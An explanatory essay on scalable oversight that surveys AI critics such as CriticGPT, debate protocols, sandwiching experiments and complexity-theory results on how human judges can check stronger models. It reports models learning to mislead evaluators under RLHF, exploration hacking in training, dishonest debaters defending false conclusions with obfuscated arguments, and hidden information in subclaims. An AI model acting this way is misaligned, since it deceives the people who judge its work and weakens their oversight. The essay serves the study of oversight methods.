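# Using AI critics to help people judge AI output, and the limits of human judgement

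## How a critic is meant to help a human judge

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably evaluate unaided. One of its older proposals is to have a second AI model, a critic, point out flaws in the first model's output. A person then decides whether the criticism is correct. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw once the critic points it out, even if they would never have found it alone.

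The proposal responds to a weakness in the way developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an output is correct, whether a human evaluator with limited time thinks it is, and what the reward model predicts the evaluator would think. Training optimizes the prediction, so correctness counts only as far as evaluators can see it. The model isn't penalized for errors they miss, and it is rewarded for errors that make the output look better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives long essays and large codebases as typical cases, since hardly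 anyone finds every factual mistake or bug in them.

It is less clear how much this incentive affects models trained with ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues reported that small models became more convincing after RLHF without becoming more correct. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accepted that the incentive exists but found major bugs in that experiment. The code had cut the reading passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. When they repaired one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

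### One function and three roles

An example in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows what the critic adds. A user asks ChatGPT for a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT is the generator, the model whose output somebody has to check. Its code uses startswith(), which tests whether one string of characters begins with another, to check whether the path is inside the directory.

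A human judge deciding whether to accept the function might try to open a file inside "/safedir", which works, and one in an unrelated folder, which the function refuses. The function seems to work, so the judge approves it. But it may also open files in "/safedir_private", because that folder's name also begins with "/safedir". In RLHF, the approval would reward the generator for writing an insecure program.

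The critic was CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to write critiques. It warned that users could get round the startswith() check with similarly named directories or with symlinks (files that redirect to another location), and recommended a command that compares paths folder by folder. A judge with no prior knowledge of file security can test the warning in a minute by creating a folder with a similar name and using the function to request a file inside it.

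The careless judge is invented, but the task was used in a real study. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, mostly students, this task and four other security problems. On four of the five, participants with an AI assistant of that time wrote insecure solutions more often than those without one, and they were also more likely to believe that their code was secure.

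### Four abilities, and a bet on the last

The case draws on four abilities that are easy to confuse: writing the function, telling good outputs from bad ones (discrimination), explaining a flaw, and checking someone else's explanation. Discrimination doesn't require being able to say what is wrong with the bad outputs.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) includes an example about the setting of a story in which a quiet king does all the work himself. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique says it should mention that the setting is a video game. Someone who skimmed the story could easily miss this, but can confirm it by reading the last line, where the narrator thanks "Minecraft Steve".

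The proposal assumes that checking is the easiest of the four. A key assumption for Saunders and colleagues is that people can evaluate the assistant's work more easily than the original task, and their example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended the broader principle that evaluation is easier than generation in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). One of his examples is that a paper for the NeurIPS conference takes more than a thousand hours to write and perhaps twelve to review, yet two committees agree on 77% of accept-or-reject decisions. The 77% is weaker evidence than it looks, because two committees that each accepted about a quarter of the papers at random would already agree on more than 60% of decisions.

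Leike also acknowledges exceptions, and one is directly relevant to the file function. If evaluators are afraid to run a program because of what it might do, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it.

A critic may help even there, because the judge no longer has to tell good answers from bad ones unaided. But the critic must be able to put the flaw into words. The critique–discrimination gap is the amount by which a model's ability to tell that an answer is bad exceeds its ability to explain the flaw to a person. Saunders and colleagues found such a gap in their summarisation models. A critic with a large gap can only warn the judge that an answer is bad, without explaining why. A judge who acts on that warning alone is trusting the critic instead of the generator, which isn't clearly an improvement.

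A valid objection proves that the function is insecure, but an invalid one is only weak evidence that it is secure, because a better critic might have found a real flaw.

### From a single critique to a debate

The proposal goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which orders tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks. There are others a person cannot perform but can judge on sight, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot. In still harder tasks, the flaws are too subtle for the person to notice, so an AI system has to point them out. Its criticisms may also have flaws, which another system can point out, and so on.

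In a debate, two models each state an answer to a question, then take turns making statements, and a judge picks the winner. One model's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of two models, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to consider only the line of argument the two models chose to pursue, not every destination or consideration. The method depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical question, though an analogy with complexity theory gives them some hope.

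CriticGPT, a simpler method, supplies one round of critique and leaves the rest to the person. A recursive version goes beyond one round. In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike justifies this by arguing that AI assistance makes the person's evaluation easier, and that the assistant is also easier to evaluate because its job is easier than the original task.

Experiments on debate usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and nobody argues against it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) describe two forms of consultancy in *Confirmation bias*. In the ordinary form, the experimenters assign the side, so that the consultant argues for the right answer half of the time. In open consultancy, the model picks the side itself, which is closer to what happens when someone asks a chatbot a question.

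### When the critic is an adversary

A set-up is adversarial when the critic gains if the judge rejects the output. Samuel Bowman's talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* explains how this works in a debate between two models. If the judge ends up 75% confident in answer A, the model arguing for A receives a small reward and its opponent a small penalty. An audience member asked why researchers don't copy peer review, where people defend what they believe. Bowman replied that peer review works because we can assume people mean what they argue, but that nobody should assume this of a language model. On this view, a criminal trial is a better comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

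Much AI assistance has no such structure. *Critique-RL* (2025) sends the critic's comments back to the model that wrote the answer, which then revises it. The critic does well when the answer improves, and there is no judge to persuade. Rewarding the critic only for the correctness of the revised answer did not produce an effective critic, because telling correct answers from incorrect ones conflicted with giving useful feedback. CriticGPT falls in between. Its training rewarded critiques that human contractors rated highly, whether or not the code was discarded.

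Rewarding a critic for rejections also rewards it for objecting to sound work. Recent designs try to limit this in different ways. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic has to name a specific requirement that the output is likely to violate, an external validator checks that requirement, and the verdict is used to train both the generator and the critic. The format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) lets the critic agree with the proposed answer instead of attacking it.

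### Scoring the judge

To find out whether a critic helps, researchers have to measure how well people judge with and without it, and accuracy alone is a poor guide. If 80 of 100 answers are right, a judge who approves everything is 80% accurate. A judge who rejects 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones is also 80% accurate, despite catching more than half of the errors.

| | Approves everything | Rejects 24 answers |
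|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Right answers rejected | 0 of 80 | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Errors among approved answers | 20 of 100 (20%) | 8 of 76 (about 11%) |

The catch rate is the share of faulty outputs that the judge rejects. Wen and colleagues report its complement, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approve, and call it the false positive rate. A false alarm is either a sound output that the judge rejects or a critic's report of a flaw that does not exist. Catches and false alarms tend to rise together. McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include an invented one.

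The judge who approves everything is practising deference, which means accepting the AI's answer because it comes from the AI. Any oversight method has to beat this baseline, which gets harder as generators improve. Let p be the share of answers that are right, c the catch rate (the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects), and f the false-alarm rate (the share of right answers that the judge rejects). The judge's accuracy is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c, while the accuracy of deference is p, so checking raises accuracy only if c/f is greater than p/(1 − p). If 80% of answers are right, the catch rate must be more than four times the false-alarm rate. The second judge's catch rate of 60% is exactly four times the false-alarm rate of 15%, so that judge is only as accurate as deference.

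If the same judge checks a generator that is right 95 times in 100, the required ratio rises to 19. The judge now scores about 84%, against 95% for approving everything. The judge still catches three of every five faulty functions, while needlessly rejecting about 14 in every 100 functions checked. That is worthwhile if a security hole does more harm than five needless rewrites, but in a study that reports only accuracy, the checking would look like a failure.

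Recchia and colleagues point out that the usual form of consultancy hides this problem. The consultant is right half of the time, so a judge who always agrees scores only 50%, and almost any protocol looks good by comparison. Experimenters use this design to get as many wrong answers to study as right ones. But someone checking a real system usually knows that it is right most of the time, and then blind agreement scores well.

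### Sandwiching

Computing a catch rate requires knowing which answers are wrong, and on the tasks that matter most, nobody knows. Sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, works around this by using tasks where a model outperforms ordinary people but falls short of experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which researchers repeat this cycle while they improve the oversight method. They aim for a method that non-experts can trust on the first attempt, without an expert to correct them.

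In their own, simpler trial, an answer key stood in for the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. The model was an ordinary chat assistant of the time, not a critic. Some participants answered exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU. Others answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story. Participants working alone got 57% of the exam questions and 49% of the story questions right. The model's best scores were 66% and 67%. Participants working with the model reached 75% and 77%, well below the published estimates for experts of 90% and 94%.

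In their trial, Bowman and colleagues analysed only four people per task, after dropping one from each group who did better alone than the model did. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which real overseers will not have. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the exam questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were significantly less likely to answer correctly. This fits a strategy of answering the questions one knows and deferring to the model on the rest. A person and a model working this way can do better together than either does alone, even if the person never spots a bad argument, but this advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions that people can.

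## The theoretical case for judging criticism instead of answers

The case for showing a judge criticism instead of a bare answer has five premises:

1. If an output is flawed, somebody could show the judge the flaw.
2. The critic can find it.
3. The judge can confirm the flaw once the critic has pointed it out.
4. The critic gains by pointing it out.
5. If the critic's objection is false, an opponent can show the judge that it is false.

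Suppose all five hold. When the generator writes a faulty program, the critic finds the fault, has a reason to report it and convinces the judge, who rejects the program. When the program is sound, every objection is false and the generator can rebut it, so the judge approves the program. The judge is right in both cases without being able to assess the whole program. A failed objection also becomes much better evidence that the output is sound, because a critic that finds every flaw fails only when there are none. A generator in training could then win approval only for work in which nobody can show a flaw.

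How well a critic finds flaws depends mostly on the AI. But people must also be able to confirm those flaws and follow the rebuttals of false objections, and better models won't necessarily help them do either. The critic's incentives also depend on the judges, because if judges accept false objections, the critic is rewarded for making them. Whether a flaw can be shown at all depends partly on the judge too, since some flaws may be impossible to explain in words a layperson understands.

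In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that debate needs two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which is truthful, and they suspect that this may be unrealistic. Irving and colleagues thought equal ability was easy to arrange, because the same model can play both sides. They also did not require either debater to lie, since each may choose which answer to defend and both may choose the same one. They hoped that honesty would win because lies are easier to refute than to sustain, so truthfulness is meant to result from the debate rather than be assumed at the start.

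Irving and colleagues imagine a human judge deciding a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says that the proof is wrong and that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. The dispute narrows to a single inference. The premises are that a certain object is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that there is only one such functor, and that a functor has only one left adjoint. The conclusion is that there is only one such object. Alice accepts the premises but denies the conclusion. A judge who has no idea what the words mean can still see that the conclusion follows, and rule against her. Alice can't switch to another lemma, because she has committed herself to the location of the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy. They didn't know whether people are good at checking inferences full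 of unfamiliar words, or whether a model could hide a flaw that people would miss.

### What each round of criticism adds

Irving and colleagues made the argument more precise with an analogy from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They assumed that the models supplying answers and criticism have unlimited computing power. The models' help is worth more if it lets the judge settle harder questions.

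| What the judge receives | What the judge can settle | Complexity class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| A proposed answer | Is there an answer that passes the judge's check? | NP |
| An answer and one critique | Is there an answer that survives every possible critique? | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A debate whose length may grow polynomially with the question | Can one side win whatever the other side says? | PSPACE |

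P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, a university may want to fit 500 exams into 20 time slots so that no student has two at once. Finding such a timetable could take an enormous search, but checking one only requires going through each student's exams.

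Nobody has proved that NP contains any problem outside P. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponential-time hypothesis is false, as Fortnow and Gasarch reported on their blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026). That hypothesis is a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP and concerns how long one NP problem takes to solve. P versus NP remains open. If the two classes are equal, the judge in this analogy could in principle do alone whatever a debate with any fixed number of rounds could do.

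With one critique, a judge can handle problems at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP. Suppose an engineer wants to replace a circuit with one half the size that gives the same output for every input. A generator can propose a smaller circuit, but if the circuit has 100 input wires, a judge without a critic would have to test about 10³⁰ combinations. A critic that finds an input for which the two circuits differ can show it to the judge, who only has to run both circuits on that input to see that the proposal is wrong. Saunders and colleagues describe problems at this level as asking for an answer that has no recognizable critique, so people only have to recognize good critiques.

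Saunders and colleagues placed training methods in the same hierarchy of complexity classes. Imitating human demonstrations corresponds to P, and RLHF corresponds to NP, since people evaluate answers they may not have been able to produce. They were unsure whether iterative refinement, in which people edit the model's answers directly, goes beyond P, because a person still has to write the improvement. They expected iterative refinement to become less useful as models become more capable.

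Each further exchange adds a level. If the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

### Optimal play and a judge made to order

This result depends on optimal play, meaning each side always makes the best available move. An amateur can tell which of two professional Go players is probably better by watching one game and counting the score, without understanding the moves. But the amateur can learn little from a game between weak players about who should have won from the opening position. Similarly, a false answer can win a debate just because the honest side missed the right objection.

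Training would therefore have to produce debaters that play close to optimally. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. One obstacle it describes is exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain winning arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. The paper offers some ideas for ruling this out, but no reliable method.

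The assumptions about the judge are just as demanding. The theorem states that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal debate gives the right answer. That judge is a program designed for the problem, and it never makes a mistake. A human judge can't be designed this way. Irving and colleagues concluded that above some threshold of judge ability, only the models' abilities limit debate, and that experiments would have to determine whether people are above it.

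In 2018, Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with a judge that did make mistakes, an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its lit pixels. When the pixels were random, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time otherwise. The successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspected this was because the debaters could reveal only lit pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules didn't allow it.

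### Finding one wrong step in 1,024

A simpler example shows the whole method. Alice adds up 1,024 invoices and reports the total. She misreads invoice 700, so her running total is correct through invoice 699 and wrong after that. Bob also adds them up and says her total is wrong. The judge doesn't have time to add up the invoices.

In the first round, Alice states her running total after invoice 512. It is correct, so Bob accepts it and disputes the second half. She then states her total after invoice 768, which is wrong, so Bob disputes invoices 513 to 768. Her total after invoice 640 is correct, which leaves invoices 641 to 768. Each round halves the number of disputed invoices, so after ten rounds only invoice 700 is left of the original 1,024. The judge adds that invoice's amount to the total both sides accept for the first 699 and sees that Alice's total after invoice 700 is wrong.

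Alice can't hide a wrong total by lying about a midpoint. If a midpoint figure is false, Bob disputes the stretch before it, and if it is true, he disputes the stretch after it. Either way, the remaining stretch starts from a true figure and ends in a false one, so when only one step is left, that step must be wrong. If Alice's total is right and she reports every midpoint truthfully, Bob loses if he makes a false objection, because he can only lead the judge to a correct addition.

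Twenty rounds would be enough for a million steps, and thirty for a billion. Irving and colleagues apply the same idea to counting the prime numbers below a very large number. Alice states how many there are, Bob picks the half of the range where her count is wrong, and they continue until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

The judge's work barely grows, but both debaters still have to do the whole calculation. That is a serious obstacle for real models. Unlike the debaters in the theorem, they don't have unlimited computing power, so they can't count primes one by one up to a number with hundreds of digits.

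Halving also fails when the calculation involves chance. Suppose Alice simulates an economy and chooses every random event herself. She can make each event plausible while steering the simulation to an outcome that would almost never happen. Bob knows the result is misleading, but he has no wrong step to point to. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

### Limiting the honest side's work

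*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) dealt with both difficulties. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest side must be able to win without doing much more work than the task requires, even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The judge must do much less work than the honest side. Without the limit on the honest side's work, a liar might win with an obfuscated argument, which is quick to produce but would take the honest side impossibly long to refute.

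They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. The task is a long procedure that consults the oracle repeatedly. In their example, a researcher wants to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions tell the model to search for studies, discard those with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. The oracle judges whether a study has a clear flaw. The right result is whatever the procedure would have produced if people had answered every such question.

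In the debate protocol, one debater, Alice, writes out every step of a procedure. The other, Bob, names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a procedure of T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T × log T steps, but the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however large T is. A person training a model to write contracts might therefore have to read only a few sentences of each contract, however long it was. One version of the protocol uses halving. Another uses cross-examination, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other, so a liar has trouble keeping its story consistent.

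A further version allows for people who disagree. At each uncertain step, Alice states a probability, and both debaters help generate a random number that determines what happens next. Neither debater can control the outcome, which solves the problem with the simulated economy. If Alice says that three in four people would find a flaw in a caffeine study and Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

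This works only if small errors in those probabilities don't change the result much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number K. If every probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with K², so the protocol saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

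The amount of human judgement needed can be constant and still be large. Under the protocol's formula, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgement when K is 1. The formula's constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version might need far fewer samples. But the theorem guarantees only that the number won't grow with the length of the task.

The simplest theorems assume that the human answer to each question is fixed and correct. The noisy version lets answers vary at random but still takes the overall distribution of human answers as the standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when people are wrong about some questions. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that people could have checked the whole argument given enough time.

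### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) study how little of a debate a judge can read and still decide correctly. They measure this by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits the judge must inspect across the original input and everything the debaters have written.

Suppose the disputed calculation is a circuit of 1,024 simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads ten bits to learn which gate Bob means, since ten bits can distinguish 1,024 locations, and three more to learn the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is 13 bits, and it would be only 43 for a circuit of a trillion gates. The ten bits locate the disputed gate, as Bob's ten choices do in the halving game, but here he identifies it all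 at once.

The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads ten bits, choosing each based on the ones before, can reach at most about a thousand different places in the input and transcript. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit input, the judge must read at least 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give "around 20" as the number needed for inputs of that size, but this is the minimum, and their general upper limit is somewhat higher. That limit still grows only with the logarithm of the input's length for every problem in PSPACE, and for a slightly larger class in which the judge also receives fixed advice for each input length.

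These numbers are an optimistic estimate of the time a human judge would need. The theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit or misapplies a rule. Answering a single query about a contract might also mean deciding whether a clause is fair, which takes judgement that checking a logic gate does not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list questions about human values and debaters with limited computing power among the open problems.

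### Whether the judge needs an opponent for the generator

In complexity theory, a polynomial-time judge can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE without a critic, by questioning one untrusted model, if the task has a precise mathematical definition. The method breaks down when the task depends on a black box such as human judgement. Adding a second model with the opposite interest restores the result, which is the strongest theoretical reason for having a critic.

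Chen and colleagues show that one model can sometimes be enough even with a black box. Their main condition is that the answer must be robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small share of the human judgements behind it change. If a robust answer is wrong, more than that small share of the judgements supporting it must be wrong, and random spot checks will probably find one. If up to 5% of the judgements could change without affecting the answer, this takes on the order of 20 checks. But if a single misplaced comma can ruin a contract, spot checks will usually miss it, and the judge needs a critic to point it out.

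A critic with limited computing power may not know where to look for errors either. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this situation. Alice supports a claim by breaking it into smaller ones, and Bob either disputes one of these or objects that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. If he can demonstrate this sensitivity, Alice loses.

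In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice lists two thirds of the papers as doing so. If the claim is false, at most half do, so at least a quarter of the papers on her list don't belong there. Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one listed paper at random. But if Alice lists 50 out of 99 papers, one bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object to the argument instead.

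When the smaller claims also need breaking down, Bob's chances at each level multiply. With five levels of 99 claims each, the full argument has about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking out a false claim at each level, a single debate has at least a 1-in-1,024 chance of catching one, and about 3,000 debates catch it with 95% probability. That is far less work than checking every claim, but still a lot for one answer. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same kind of argument while it treats human judgement as a black box. To do better, theorists would have to assume something about how people judge.

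### When people define the right answer

We can learn little about human error from theorems that treat human judgement as a black box, because they use people's answers to define what is correct. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, make this point about doubly-efficient debate. If everyone who reads a caffeine study misses the same flaw, the theorem counts the study as having no flaw.

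Buhl and colleagues imagine an exhaustive process in which a judge rules on every branch of argument and counterargument. A theorem can show that a debate gives nearly the same result with a fraction of the work. Whether the process reaches the truth is a separate question, and to test it they propose trial debates in fields like mathematics, where researchers can compare human verdicts with known answers. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would not. They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the whole argument to secure.

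Zhang and colleagues instead assume that claims are objectively true or false and that people make mistakes when they check them. They study a person questioning a single model, with no critic. Each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives the person another chance to reject a true one by mistake. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements, and someone checking a sound schedule has a 1% chance of wrongly seeing a conflict with each one. If those mistakes are independent, the person will reject the schedule about 39% of the time.

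A critic that has to name one conflict would reduce those 50 chances of a mistake to one. People may judge one narrow question more reliably than fifty, which is a benefit that the theorems with perfect judges leave out. But the choice of question also matters more, because a dishonest critic would pick the requirement that the judge is most likely to misread.

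## Theoretical reasons the judge can still be fooled

### A mistake that neither side can find

In the invoice example, Bob could expose Alice's false total because he had added up the invoices himself and knew whether her figure was right at every midpoint. If he knew only that the final total was wrong, he would have to guess which half to dispute each time, and his chance of reaching the misread invoice after ten guesses would be 1 in 1,024.

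*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters can deliberately use obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flawed step that neither side can locate, even when both know that the conclusion is wrong. In the experiments, people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. Barnes and Christiano kept changing the rules to stop simpler tricks. For example, a dishonest debater could use an ambiguous word and later choose whichever meaning was convenient, so a new rule let the opponent ask about the word, and a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate had to answer. Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments.

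Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with a 1,000-step argument. The conclusion follows only if every step is right, and one is wrong. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, perhaps because they can test it another way, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, the chance of finding the mistake is 1 in 1,000. To have a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 950 different steps, which is almost as much work as reading the whole argument.

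The judge can't distinguish a sound argument from one with a flaw that Bob can't find. If Alice's argument is sound, a dishonest Bob can claim that it contains a mistake he can't locate. If it has such a flaw, an honest Bob has to say the same thing. A judge who accepts this claim will also reject sound arguments, while one who requires Bob to identify the faulty step will accept flawed ones.

For example, a computer can quickly establish that a number with hundreds of digits isn't prime, but there is no known fast method for finding its factors. If Alice claims that the number is prime, she can divide the possible factors into two ranges and say that neither contains one. Bob can test the number and learn that she is wrong, but if he could always say which range to dispute, he could find a factor. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because Bob could explain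 to the judge that finding factors is far harder than testing whether a number is prime. The judge would then expect him to have trouble finding the mistake.

Barnes and Christiano also describe a method in formal logic for defending any false conclusion. Alice picks a statement that neither side can settle and that has an even chance of being true. She claims that the statement is true and that, if it is true, her conclusion follows. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which. She can defend each claim in a similar way, so ten rounds produce 1,024 claims, only one of which is false. In ordinary language, she would pick statements that sound like something an honest debater would say. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

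Honest arguments could also become long and fragile. One of the researchers' arguments had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to rule for the honest side on the smallest questions, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

This undermines the result that longer debates let a judge settle harder questions, because that result assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions with a proof short enough for a debater to write out in full and for the judge to check using random numbers. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit and requires Alice to write out every step. For a large change to a program, she would have to document why every piece of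 the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer the best reply so far. Bob no longer has to find the mistake. He only has to say how likely each part of the argument is to be right, and Alice has to show that his probabilities are wrong. The debate runs as follows:

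1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states how likely he thinks each possible answer is. Alice receives a small payment if a random draw from Bob's probabilities matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks her claim into smaller claims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. These imply a new probability for the larger claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she gains and he loses. If it differs in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
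5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with it.
6. When the claims are small enough, a person judges the last one, and the final payment depends on how far Bob's probability was from that person's answer.

Suppose Alice splits her false 1,000-step argument into ten parts of 100 steps. Bob says that one part contains the mistake but that it is equally likely to be in any of them, so he gives each part a 10% chance of being wrong. Alice picks a part and splits it into ten, and Bob gives each of those a 1% chance. After one more split they reach a single step, and Bob gives it a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

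Alice can now bet that the step is right. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it is, and she gains 0.1 points, because Bob was off by 0.1 percentage points. In the remaining case she has picked the bad step and loses 99.9 points. On average she gains nothing. She doesn't know where the mistake is, so she can't do better.

This is a little like code review, where a reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where one is likely to be and ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and colleagues want Alice to supply enough tests that the code is probably right even if Bob has doubts about each one. If she can't, Bob can give her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that he is being unreasonable.

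Their theorem states that, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that keeps her from profiting from false answers on average and doesn't require vastly more computing power than hers. But they prove only that this strategy exists. Their method of constructing it requires the true answers, so nobody could use it in practice, and training would have to find something similar by other means. The upper bound on Bob's computation also rises steeply with the number of smaller claims per round. It includes a factor that is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

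### Sound arguments that lose

Letting Bob express doubt also makes things harder for an honest Alice. Suppose that all 1,000 steps are right, and a dishonest Bob says that one of them is wrong and that it is equally likely to be any of them. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but his estimate of the chance that any given step is wrong is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so Alice can expose only a tiny error whichever step she examines.

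The protocol therefore protects honest provers only if their arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define stability with a number ρ. If each smaller claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing. This must hold however the mistakes are linked, including when Bob says that exactly one step is wrong. An argument that needs all 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. For a majority claim that two thirds of the papers support, ρ is 4. To argue that this conclusion is certain to change, Bob would have to give each supporting paper about a one-in-four chance of being wrong, and Alice can expose an error that large.

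Splitting the argument differently doesn't avoid the problem. If Alice divides the 1,000 steps in half ten times, ρ is only 2 in each round, but the effect multiplies to 1,024 over the ten rounds. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows in the same way. Other protocols that treat human judgement as a black box have the same problem. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that anyone who wants to be right at least 95% of the time about such an argument, whether or not it is sound, needs at least 900 human judgements, even with an honest Bob helping the judge.

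So prover–estimator debate makes fragile arguments lose, whether they are true or false, instead of making them checkable. That is safer than accepting them, but it may rule out useful work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that future protocols could have debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and use debate for claims supported by many pieces of uncertain evidence. A contract fits neither category well, because one bad clause can ruin it and no proof checker can decide whether the clause is fair.

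The guarantee also requires an honest Alice to be able to answer all the smaller claims herself. It holds on average over a set of questions, so Alice could still get away with a false answer to a particular one. Li and colleagues' later protocol closes this gap for the same class of arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention that debaters might hide information in the smaller claims. Developers could notice some failures, because Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold if the models can't produce stable arguments that they know how to defend.

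This description follows the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the original main theorem. The earlier definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability.

### Mistakes that every judge shares

Even if Bob finds the flaw and Alice can't hide it, a person still has to judge the last claim. Using a jury can make that judgement more reliable. If five jurors each err on 25% of questions, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 10% of questions. With eleven jurors, it is wrong on about 3%.

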